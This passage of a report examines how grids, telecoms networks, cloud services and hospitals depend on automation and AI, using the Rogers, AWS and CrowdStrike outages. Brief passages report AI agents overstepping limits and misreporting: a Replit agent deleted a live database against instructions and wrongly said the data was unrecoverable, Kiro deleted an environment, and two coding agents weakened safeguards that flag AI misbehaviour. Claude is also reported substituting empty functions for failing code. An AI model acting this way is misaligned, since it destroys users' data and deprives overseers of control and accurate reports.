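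A rare, very large failure could cancel the savings from AI. Suppose AI saves a region $200 million a year in ordinary outages, but reliance on it makes a blackout on the scale of 2003 more likely. If such a blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion, the task force's range for 2003, the savings would disappear if AI raised its yearly chance by between 2 and 5 percentage points. That is a large increase, and nothing in the record suggests that today's forecasting and inspection tools add nearly that much risk. The risk would be harder to dismiss for a model that advised many control rooms at once, especially if operators had stopped practising without it. A few years of good results could not rule out an increase of that size, because even at a 5% yearly chance, the first decade would most likely pass without a blackout.

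## Telecoms, from the Rogers outage of 2022 to self-managing networks

Grid operators rely on telephone companies when restarting a grid, and those companies usually need a working network to repair a broken one. On 8 July 2022 Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, lost its network and its means of repairing it at the same time. The outage lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an investigation for Canada's telecoms regulator. The investigation describes no AI in the failure, although a simple risk-scoring algorithm contributed to it.

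### How one deleted filter stopped the network

Rogers carried its mobile, home internet, telephone and business traffic over one core network. Distribution routers connected customers' lines to the larger core routers, which sent data on to other regions and companies. Routers constantly exchange information about which routes lead where, and the full list for the internet has hundreds of thousands of entries. A filter on the distribution routers kept most of that list from reaching the core routers.

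At 4:43 a.m., during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, staff who were tidying up the settings deleted the filter. The distribution routers flooded the core with routes, which used up the core routers' memory and processing power. By 4:58 the core had crashed, and every service that ran over it stopped. A limit on how many routes a core router accepts would have prevented the crash, but Rogers had not set one.

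Rogers had first rated the whole upgrade as high risk. Its algorithm lowered the rating as each phase succeeded, and by the sixth phase the rating was "Low", so staff did not need a laboratory test or senior approval. But the success of the first five phases was weak evidence that the sixth was safe, because the sixth involved a different and more dangerous kind of change. An AI system that learned from a company's record of successful changes could make the same mistake.

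### Losing the repair tools with the network

Engineers normally reached the routers through a management network that ran over Rogers' core network. When the core failed, they lost most of what they needed to repair it.

| What engineers needed | Why they lost it | What Rogers did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to routers | The management network used the failed core | Sent technicians to the sites |
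| The routers' error logs | They could not reach the routers | Worked without them at first |
| A working operations centre | It had no link from another carrier | Sent staff there, who took about two hours to arrive |
| Phones and internet for staff | Most staff used Rogers' own services | Sent out other carriers' SIM cards, nearly five hours into the outage |

At 6:00 Rogers' chief technology officer warned two rival carriers, Bell and Telus, about possible cyberattacks, although the cause was a change Rogers' own staff had made. Engineers had made several changes that night, so they struggled to decide which one to undo. They first focused on the core routers, where the damage was, and took about 14 hours to trace the cause to the distribution routers.

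Restoring service took roughly another 12 hours. Rogers let phones back on gradually, because millions of them reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network again. If engineers had found the cause in two hours and restoration had still taken 12, the outage would have lasted about 14 hours. Engineers spent more than half of the actual outage on diagnosis, which companies now want AI to do.

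### Emergency calls and card payments

A large proportion of Rogers' customers could not reach 9-1-1, Canada's emergency number. The core network had failed but the mobile masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of looking for another carrier. Some newer phones switched carriers automatically, and some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core briefly came back. If the masts had also stopped transmitting, more phones would probably have connected to another network. Customers could have forced the switch by removing their SIM cards, but Rogers didn't tell them this.

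Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 9-1-1 networks. It also could not deliver public warnings, such as tornado alerts, to its mobile customers. The first successful alert went out at 16:25 on 9 July, more than nine hours after the outage ended.

The failure also spread to payments. Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network and a popular system for sending money between bank accounts, relied on Rogers. It announced that debit was unavailable "online and at checkout" (quoted in iPhone in Canada, *Can't Send Interac e-Transfers?*, 2022). Interac handles nearly 25 million transactions on a day like that one (Interac, 2023). It had duplicate circuits but no second carrier to take over, so the duplicates gave no protection when Rogers' whole core failed.

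During the outage, Central 1, which processes payments for other financial institutions, reported on its status page, *Alert!* (2022), that transfers between its own customers were going through. Transfers to institutions that reached Interac through Rogers waited in a queue. Interac finished adding a second carrier in June 2023, almost a year later.

### A separate management network

The remedy is out-of-band access, which lets engineers reach the equipment without using the network they are repairing. A separate management network, with its own routers and links, connects to each important router's console port, a socket through which an engineer can control the router even when it has stopped carrying traffic. Giving management traffic its own addresses on the same cables would not be enough, because a failure of the shared equipment would cut off management traffic too.

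After the outage, Rogers built a management network with its own core and used other carriers to reach the consoles at some sites. It connected its operations centre to another carrier and gave everyone on its incident teams SIM cards from other carriers. Xona recommends adding satellite links, which would help if the carriers shared a cable.

Rogers also set overload limits on its routers and replaced the risk algorithm with one that would have rated the change that caused the outage as high risk. It decided to spend $261 million on separate cores for mobile and fixed-line traffic, which limit how much of the service one mistake can stop. That project was unfinished at the time of Xona's assessment. Xona considered the shared core a normal design, so the split is less essential than the management network, which shortens repairs whatever the cause of an outage.

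### What regulators changed

Canada's industry minister gave the carriers 60 days to agree on helping one another, according to a hearing transcript from the House of Commons (2022). Twelve companies signed an agreement that September, which includes emergency roaming, in which customers of a failed network use a rival's. Xona doubts that this would have fully solved the problem in July 2022. The rivals might not have had room for the extra phones, which numbered more than 10 million, and many phones would still have needed a signal to leave a Rogers mast that seemed to be working.

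Canada's telecoms regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), has had permanent rules for reporting major outages since November 2025. According to the CRTC's summary, companies must notify the authorities within two hours and explain the cause within 30 days. Rogers took more than six and a half hours to tell the regulator about its 2022 outage. The CRTC's decision (2025) measures an outage by multiplying the number of users affected by the minutes lost. A company must report an outage that lasts at least half an hour and reaches a total of 600,000, for example 5,000 users for two hours.

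Only a complete loss of service counts towards that total, because the CRTC found poor service too hard to define and measure. If a company lost the AI that maintains its network and calls slowly became less reliable, it would probably have nothing to report under this rule for some time.

Separate management networks are still voluntary. In a September consultation, the CRTC (2025) asked which of Xona's recommendations, including this one, should become mandatory, and it was still collecting replies in August 2026. The Canadian Telecommunications Association's *Reply CRTC 2025-226* (2026) opposes new technical mandates, arguing that nobody has shown a systemic problem and that competition already pushes companies to be reliable. It adds that networks differ too much for uniform rules, since a second cable route that is sensible in a city could make service unaffordable in a remote village.

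The objection about remote villages applies well to cable routes but less well to management access, which can use a cheap satellite link. Competition is also a weak incentive, because customers cannot see how a company's engineers reach its routers. Rogers had the same commercial reasons to be reliable in 2022 and still had an outage.

The association prefers the approach of Ofcom, Britain's telecoms regulator, which leaves companies more freedom. Comms Council UK's *Ofcom publishes updated resilience guidance for telecoms providers* (2026) reports that Ofcom expects core sites to survive at least five days without mains power, to match the time allowed for restarting the electricity grid. Ofcom considers about four hours of backup good practice for powered street cabinets. The guidance also covers the risks of automation and AI and makes company boards accountable for resilience.

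### Six levels of network autonomy

Telecoms companies want AI because their networks produce more alarms than people can read. TM Forum, an industry association of carriers and their suppliers, grades autonomy from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself in all situations. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) lists the five activities that it scores:

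- noticing what is happening;
- working out why;
- deciding what to do;
- carrying out the decision;
- setting the goal.

At the lower levels, software takes over some routine work. At level 3 it helps people decide, and at level 4 it does the first four activities itself while people still help set the goal. A level 4 rating applies to one job in one part of a network, such as managing faults in the radio equipment. A company can therefore advertise level 4 while running most of its network at level 2.

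NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, received the country's first level 4 validation in June 2026, for a system it built with the equipment maker Ericsson. The system deals with weather that bends radio signals and degrades broadband delivered to homes by radio. An AI agent predicts the problem, finds the cause, makes a correction and undoes it if it doesn't work. Ericsson says no person takes part in the "standard operational flow", which still allows unusual cases to go to staff.

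### Which companies claim level 4, and who checks

China Mobile has the largest deployment that TM Forum has measured. ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026) reports that the company's autonomous fault management covers regions with 660 million subscribers. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* names Indonesia's Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison and Telkomsel and Denmark's TDC Net among the companies with certificates for their progress.

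By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 companies, according to Telecoms Tech News. TelecomTV gives a higher total, 48 certificates, for an earlier date, possibly because some were for lower levels. Progress across whole networks is much slower. TM Forum places the industry between levels 1.5 and 2.1 in one estimate and between 2 and 3 in another. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a survey with TM Forum, only 6% of companies said they ran highly autonomous networks. Analysys Mason's *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (2026) reports that many companies have AI trials that look good in controlled conditions but cannot be moved to live networks.

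The industry does most of its own checking. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* describes TM Forum's evaluation tool, which 45 companies have used, as a self-assessment. The validation scheme, which began in June 2025, adds a review by TM Forum, but carriers and equipment makers help write the criteria, as TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* explains. Shared criteria are still better than each company defining level 4 for itself, but none of the five scored activities measures how well the network would run if the AI disappeared.

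### If the AI disappears

Whether a carrier could reach its AI during an outage depends on where the model runs. Some models run in another company's data centres. *TM Forum DTW Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) promotes a framework for AI agents in network operations, backed by Microsoft's cloud services, and cites the American carrier AT&T as an example of faster incident handling. Xona observed that carriers moved their operational support software to the cloud before the network itself, and that relying on public clouds affects how well they can withstand failures.

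To repair a router, an agent in the cloud needs one connection from the cloud to the carrier and another from the carrier's management system to the router. In Rogers' 2022 network, both would probably have crossed the failed core. A separate management network protects the second connection, but the carrier must also buy the first from another provider. The cloud itself may still fail, sometimes because of its own automation. A smaller local model would need neither the outside connection nor the cloud, as in a grid control room. In a drill, a carrier could cut the AI off from the customer network and check whether it can still log in to a core router.

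If the AI disappeared while the network was healthy, routers would normally keep their existing settings, though at NBN Co broadband could slow down in some weather until staff stepped in or the weather changed. Losing the AI halfway through a change is more dangerous. If an agent is altering 100 routers and disappears after 50, the altered routers may have settings that are incompatible with the rest.

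Routers can be set to restore their old settings unless whoever made a change confirms it within a time limit. If the change cuts that person off from the router, it is reversed automatically. The timer runs on the router itself, so it would work equally well if an AI agent lost contact. Rogers had not switched this feature on in 2022, and Xona could not tell whether it would have prevented the outage.

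Carriers still have people to take over, but the teams that review unusual cases may be far too small to do everything. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 carriers and found none that had removed human reviewers from unusual cases. If a network has 1,000 faults a day and the AI fixes 950, losing the AI would leave the same staff with twenty times as many faults to handle. Fully manual operation is therefore an unrealistic fallback for a large carrier, which would need simpler software to sort the alarms and leave the most urgent ones to people.

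### Automation in recent outages

The overload limit that Rogers lacked can also cause an outage. On 8 November 2023 the Australian carrier Optus received a surge of routing information, and many of its routers reached a preset limit and disconnected themselves. More than 10 million people and 400,000 businesses lost service, most for many hours, and engineers had to visit some sites to bring routers back. The limit probably kept the routers from crashing, but a crash would have affected customers in much the same way. With a safer setting, each router might have ignored the extra routes and stayed connected.

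Optus had a smaller but deadlier failure on 18 September 2025. A routine firewall upgrade blocked about 600 emergency calls over 13 hours, and at least four people who had tried to call died, though some might have died even if their calls had connected. Ordinary calls still worked, so the network looked healthy, and Optus learned of the problem from customers. An AI system that monitored only total call traffic could have missed it too. Regular automatic test calls to the emergency service would be a more dependable check.

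There is little public evidence yet that AI has shortened a major telecoms outage. At Rogers, a model with the router logs and a list of that night's changes might have connected the flood of routes to the deleted filter within minutes. But the logs were on routers that nobody could reach, and without a separate management network, the AI would have had as little information as the engineers did.

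## Software, from the AWS outage of October 2025 to code maintained by AI

At Rogers, people brought the network down by deleting a filter. The outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on 19 and 20 October 2025 began in automated programs meant to keep a database reachable. Those programs did not use AI. AWS and its competitors have since started selling AI agents that diagnose and repair failures in live systems. AI also now does much of the work of writing and maintaining software, including some of the software that AI runs on.

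### How two programs emptied an address record

The failure began in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular region. Many customers there, and many of AWS's own services, store data in a database service called DynamoDB. To reach DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses.

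AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how automation kept that directory up to date. A program called the Planner checked the machines that handled DynamoDB's traffic and regularly produced a new plan listing which machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently in separate groups of data centres. Each wrote the latest plan into the directory, so updates would continue if one copy broke.

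Call the two copies involved Enactor A and Enactor B. The failure went like this:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them.
3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped it.
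4. Enactor B began its usual clean-up and deleted plans that were many versions old, including the one Enactor A had just applied.
5. The deletion left the address record empty. It also left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

Running extra copies of the Enactor protected AWS if one broke down, but it also made this failure possible, because the race required more than one Enactor.

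### Why recovery took another twelve hours

The record went empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS in 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but the last of the main services did not recover until the following afternoon.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record went empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identified DNS as the source |
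| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes brought back important internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finished restoring the records, but new servers still would not start |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers began to start, many without a working network connection |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched off an automatic safety feature that was removing healthy equipment |
| 10:36 a.m. | New servers started normally again |
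| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main services recovered |

The delay began in EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers. EC2's management software keeps a lease on each physical machine, a temporary record that the machine is under its control. It checks in with the machine every few minutes to renew the lease. Those checks needed the DynamoDB database, so the leases gradually expired while it was unreachable, and EC2 would not start new servers on a machine without a lease.

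When DynamoDB returned, the management software tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts expired before the software could finish them, and each expired attempt created more work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 60,000 machines need leases, the software handles 1,000 requests a minute in order, and a request expires after 20 minutes. The first 20,000 machines get leases. The other 40,000 requests expire, and the software adds new ones at the back of the queue. It then spends 40 minutes on the expired requests, by which time the new ones have expired too, so it stays fully busy without ever issuing another lease.

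This is a metastable failure, like the simulated server that stayed overloaded because customers kept repeating their requests. AWS had no established procedure for it. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting the management software in stages, which emptied the queues. In the invented example, clearing the queue and admitting 20,000 requests at a time would take 40 minutes.

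The new servers then needed network settings, but hours of delayed changes had built up, so many servers started before their settings arrived. AWS's load balancers, which spread customers' requests across servers, run automatic health checks, and these checks failed on healthy equipment. The software removed that equipment from service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again. Engineers ended those errors by turning off the automatic removal.

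Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, had a similar problem. Its automation tried to replace servers whose login credentials had expired, but the replacements could not start, so databases got stuck mid-repair. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended. In both cases, an automatic repair that works for a few broken machines did harm when the fault was not in the machines themselves. An AI agent that could monitor only the load balancers might have made the same mistake.

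### What kept working

Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, in line with AWS's principle of static stability, but this didn't help customers whose programs needed DynamoDB. heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours, along with Amazon's own video and music streaming. Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, although the copies lagged behind.

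AWS customers also could not open or update support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system returned wrong responses, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. DynamoDB stayed in service without this automation, presumably because engineers had other ways to update the DNS records.

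A short delay in diagnosis can lengthen an outage by much more than the delay itself, so AI might have shortened the AWS outage even though finding the original fault took only 50 minutes of the 14 and a half hours. At Rogers, diagnosis took more than half the time. The AWS leases expired gradually, so if an agent had helped engineers restore the records within 20 minutes, far fewer leases would have lapsed, and the management software might have renewed them without getting stuck.

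### AI agents that repair live systems

AWS previewed its DevOps Agent in December 2025, about six weeks after the outage, and made it generally available in spring 2026. When an alarm goes off, the agent compares logs, performance measurements, code and recent changes to look for the cause. InfoQ (2026) quotes an AWS engineer who wrote that this routinely takes a person hours at two in the morning. AWS says the agent then writes a plan to fix the fault, check that the fix worked and reverse it if necessary. It can also give another agent, such as AWS's Kiro, instructions for changing the code.

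Microsoft's equivalent for its Azure cloud is the SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. It became generally available in March 2026. Microsoft reports using more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, where they have handled over 35,000 incidents and save more than 20,000 hours of engineers' time a month. That is roughly the work of 125 full-time people. If the agents disappeared, Microsoft could probably find that many engineers, but a small company might not be able to find enough people to replace its own agents. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes such agents as especially helpful to smaller teams.

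An early version of the Azure agent needed a person's approval for every action it took on a customer's behalf, according to an older Microsoft guide. Now, in Review mode, the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure, such as restarting an application, and an administrator approves or refuses it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. In both modes, it takes some actions, such as sending emails, without asking for approval.

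Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents in production, meaning the systems in live use, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous. A customer who overlooks this setting could give the agent more freedom than Microsoft advises.

Microsoft also suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the kinds that staff always approve. This is sensible for routine faults, but it has the same weakness as Rogers' risk algorithm, because a month of ordinary restarts provides little evidence of how the agent will behave in an exceptional failure.

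### How often the agents are right

According to a summary on daily.dev, the AWS agent identified root causes with 94% accuracy in preview and cut repair time by up to 75%. These are AWS's figures for its own product, and the 75% is the best result. At 94% accuracy, the agent would still misdiagnose 60 incidents in every 1,000. Those 60 may include a large share of the serious ones, since a fault that nobody has seen before is harder to recognise. AWS's own engineers had no procedure for the lease problem, so an agent that relied on past incidents and written instructions would have had little relevant information.

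Public tests from early 2025 gave much lower scores. In ITBench, a benchmark from IBM, agents resolved 13.8% of the site-reliability problems. In OpenRCA, which asks a model to find the cause of a failure in a large set of logs and measurements, the best model solved 11.3% of 335 cases. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The gap between them and AWS's 94% also comes partly from differences in the tasks, since AWS's figure covers whatever problems its preview customers brought.

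A better test for a utility or bank would be to replay its own past incidents, including the worst ones, and count separately how often the agent finds the cause and how often its proposed repair would have made matters worse. A wrong diagnosis wastes a few minutes if a person rejects it, but it can cause a new outage if the agent acts on it.

### Outages that agents caused

Agents have already caused a few outages, most of them small. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's programming agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him, incorrectly, that he could not recover the data. If he had believed it, he would have lost the data permanently.

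The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the AI agent Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service that shows customers their costs. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon said the interruption affected one service in one region and blamed human error, saying an employee had given the agent broader access than intended. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the agent as a cause. An agent that works faster than anyone can read its changes needs tighter permissions than a person, and whoever sets those permissions will sometimes get them wrong.

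Agents can also damage the monitoring people use to notice faults. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an OpenAI incident report from October 2026, in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. No service stopped, but such a case is dangerous because everything looks normal, as it did when FirstEnergy's alarms failed silently.

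All of these cases were much smaller than the AWS outage. There is no public count of the outages that agents have prevented, but if Microsoft's figure of 35,000 incidents is even roughly right, prevented outages probably far outnumber these cases. A fair comparison would also weigh their severity.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Dependence on AI to maintain code builds up more slowly than dependence on a repair agent. The best-documented example is Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Its team wrote it mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and their mistakes caused crashes and memory leaks. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought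 Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the result, but his account is unusually open about what went wrong.

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to the translation, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when it went wrong, for example when Claude began substituting empty functions for ones that would not compile.

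The job would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features, so in practice nobody would have done it.

Bun's tests contain more than a million checks, and the new version passed all of them before Sumner merged it. It still had 19 known regressions, where something that used to work no longer did. The team has fixed them. In one case, Claude had left a temporary number in place, which cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, though evidently none of the tests did.

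Daniel Vaughan's *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) calls the project a cautionary tale about how much passing tests can prove, and points to 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, sections where Rust's compiler relaxes some of its memory checks. Sumner replies, in effect, that these cover about 4% of the code, most are a single line, and many exist because Bun uses libraries in other languages. The Zig code had none of Rust's guarantees, so the unsafe blocks are unfinished work more than a step backwards. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version of Bun.

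### Other large rewrites

GitHub, which stores code for millions of programmers, has rewritten the software that runs its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents.

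Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. But a team supported that engineer. Reading the resulting 800,000 lines once, at 400 lines an hour, would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Finishing within 14.5 weeks would take three to four people reading full time.

Programmers long regarded complete rewrites as a classic mistake, because they took years and gave customers nothing new. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics, and lists rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord alongside those at Bun and GitHub. Microsoft moved the software behind another of its assistants from Python to Rust while customers were using it, according to *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026).

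### Who could maintain the code without AI

Whether people could maintain the code without AI depends partly on whether they ever understood it. Sumner asked for a close translation so that his team would recognise the code, and says anyone who understands the Zig version can understand the Rust one. Bun's team could probably maintain it by hand, as they did the original.

An OpenAI product built without any human-written code to start from is a harder case. OpenAI reports that three engineers directing its Codex agent produced about a million lines in five months. The code is "optimized first for Codex's legibility", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in a Hacker News discussion. One commenter objected that engineers think about having to read the code and fix it when it breaks, whereas OpenAI expects the agent to do both. If Codex vanished, the three engineers would need about 21 weeks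 just to read the million lines once at 400 lines an hour, nearly as long as it took to produce them.

Anthropic may be among the companies most dependent on AI. It reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. A company that lost its AI could build less, but it would still have to repair its existing code, and there is much more of that code per person than there used to be.

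Against this, losing the AI doesn't delete the code or stop it from running, and three things remain that help people repair it:

- Tests show whether a change has broken something. Bun's are written in a different language from Bun itself, so they work whoever or whatever makes the change.
- Documentation records why the code looks as it does. The guide that Sumner wrote with Claude explains how each pattern in Zig became a pattern in Rust.
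- Another company's model can read the code, since programming languages are the same for every model.

This reply is convincing for an outage or a withdrawal. During an outage of a few hours, most changes can wait, though an urgent security fix may not. After a withdrawal, a rival model could probably take over within days or weeks if good tests are in place. The Pentagon's experience suggests that getting the new model approved and rebuilding workflows would take longer than getting a first useful repair from it.

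The reply is weaker for an ordered shutdown that covers every capable model. Tests can show that a repair is wrong but not how to make the right one, and the filename limit shows that they miss things. AI-written documentation may also be out of date or wrong in ways that nobody has checked. Repairs would then depend largely on how many people had kept their programming skills. A company could measure its dependence on AI by choosing an AI-written component each quarter and timing an engineer as they fix a real bug in it without AI. This is a more direct measure than a count of AI-written lines.

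### When AI repairs the cloud it runs on

A repair agent has a circular dependence if it runs on the cloud it repairs. AWS News Feed (2025) shows that the DevOps Agent's preview was available only in Northern Virginia, the region that had failed in October, although the agent could monitor applications in any region. If the failure had recurred during the preview, even a customer with servers in Europe might have lost the agent.

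AWS's engineers had a version of this problem in October 2025, without any AI. Some of the internal tools they needed for recovery depended on DynamoDB, so they had to get those tools working before they could finish, and an AI repair agent would have been one more thing to restore.

The obvious remedy is to run the agent in a different company's cloud from the systems it monitors. Microsoft says its agent can gather evidence from a customer's AWS and Google systems, and AWS has added support for Azure to its own agent. A customer could therefore use each company's agent to monitor systems in the other's cloud.

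This is a real improvement, but an outside agent still has to log in. During the October outage, the AWS service that issues temporary credentials returned errors for about an hour and a half after the failure began, and again for about as long the next morning. An agent running normally on Azure could still have been locked out of AWS if it needed new credentials during those hours. Rogers' engineers had the same problem with their routers, and the solution is similar: an emergency login that doesn't rely on the system under repair, which staff test regularly and keep well protected.

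Even then, an outside agent can only repair what the customer controls. No customer could have refilled DynamoDB's address record. At most, an agent could have moved the customer's work to another region, and if thousands of agents had done that at once, they might have overloaded that region.

### AI that maintains the software serving it

This loop is more direct at AI companies, where some coding tools run on software that the same AI helped write. Claude rewrote Bun in Rust, and Claude Code has run on that version since June 2026. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. A serious bug in Bun could therefore disable the tool that Bun's team would normally use to fix it. GitHub has a similar loop because its engineers used Copilot to rebuild the software that Copilot runs on.

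These loops are fairly easy to break today, because engineers can return to an earlier version of the tool and Sumner's team can still work by hand. A loop would be harder to break in the software that takes in users' requests and runs the model to answer them. If a bad change there stops the model, every tool that uses the model stops too.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most useful figures on how far AI has taken over this work. It estimates how often OpenAI's agents finish different kinds of task without human help. EconoTimes reports that the estimate for 1 August to 18 October 2026 was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the other 75% of the coding tasks as failures. That is a little harsh, because the 75% would also include tasks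 where the agent needed only a single correction from a person.

The two figures imply different consequences if the AI is suddenly lost. If the agents watching a training run disappear, OpenAI may waste expensive computing time before a person notices a fault, but customers still have service. Problems in the serving code affect customers immediately, but people still take part in most tasks on that code. The engineers who would have to restore a failed model therefore still get practice, for now, on the code they would need to repair.

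That may not last. In October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not account for all of the rise. If the figure for serving code also climbed towards 79%, fewer engineers would work on that code regularly, and the loop would tighten without anyone planning it.

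An AI company can prepare by keeping a separate copy of its model for engineers only, on different machines and an older version of the serving software, so that one bad change can't disable both copies. A competitor's model would be another fallback, although it could be down on the same day, as the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026 showed. The simplest protection is a procedure for restoring the last working version of the software without using AI, which staff have practised with the agents switched off.

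OpenAI's survey asked its researchers, hypothetically, what they would give up to keep the agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power. A team that actually gave up the staff would have fewer people to repair the agents when they failed.

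## Hospitals and the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, disrupting airlines, banks and emergency services. People had to repair many of the computers by hand, whereas AWS's engineers could repair its database failure of October 2025 for everyone. Hospitals are especially informative because they already had plans for working without computers, and because researchers have measured what happens to patients when hospitals lose their computers for weeks.

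### How one extra field crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on each of a customer's computers and looks for signs of an attack. Falcon uses AI, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a separate set of rules that the company's engineers write to describe how attackers behave.

A new kind of rule, introduced in February 2024, had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm at first, because every such rule, including those used in tests, accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value there. Falcon read past the end of its list of 20 values into an invalid part of the computer's memory and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

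CrowdStrike checked new rules with a program built on the mistaken assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. Four earlier releases had worked without trouble, as had the first five phases of Rogers' upgrade.

CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither precaution applied to new rules. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, and had noticed the problem before going further, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages too and gives customers more control over when they receive them, but customers who delay new rules are protected later against new attacks.

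### Why people had to repair so many by hand

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). This protected computers that had not yet received the update but did little for those that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so a crashed computer usually crashed again before it could download the correction. Some computers did download it in time, though Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* warned users that this might take 15 to 20 restarts. On other computers, someone had to start Windows in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. Technicians normally repair office computers remotely, but most of their tools need Windows to be running, so they, like Rogers' engineers, lost their usual means of repair in the same failure they had to fix.

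Hospitals encrypt their computers' disks to protect patients' data from thieves, and this slowed the repairs. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers had crashed, and staff needed a 48-character recovery code for each. Healthcare Brew's *A look at how Mass General Brigham recovered from the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that each repair took 15 to 20 minutes, which adds up to as much as 15,000 hours. The group's technicians then put a program on a USB stick that reduced the job to a few clicks, so any employee could do it. At the peak, staff restored about 2,000 computers an hour.

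Duke Health in North Carolina had 22,000 crashed computers and another 18,000 that would have crashed if anyone had restarted them. According to The Star's *A medical drama unfolded at US hospital* (2024), staff put yellow sticky notes on the computers they needed most. More than 100 technicians repaired those first, until half the computers in every unit worked. Nearly all the computers were working again within 72 hours.

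An AI model that a hospital rents over the internet would probably be easier to restore, since the supplier could repair it in its own data centres. The CrowdStrike failure is therefore a better guide to how many customers one supplier can affect than to how long they would wait for a repair. It is more comparable to a failure of AI installed on a hospital's own equipment, such as a scanner.

### Who failed, and who didn't

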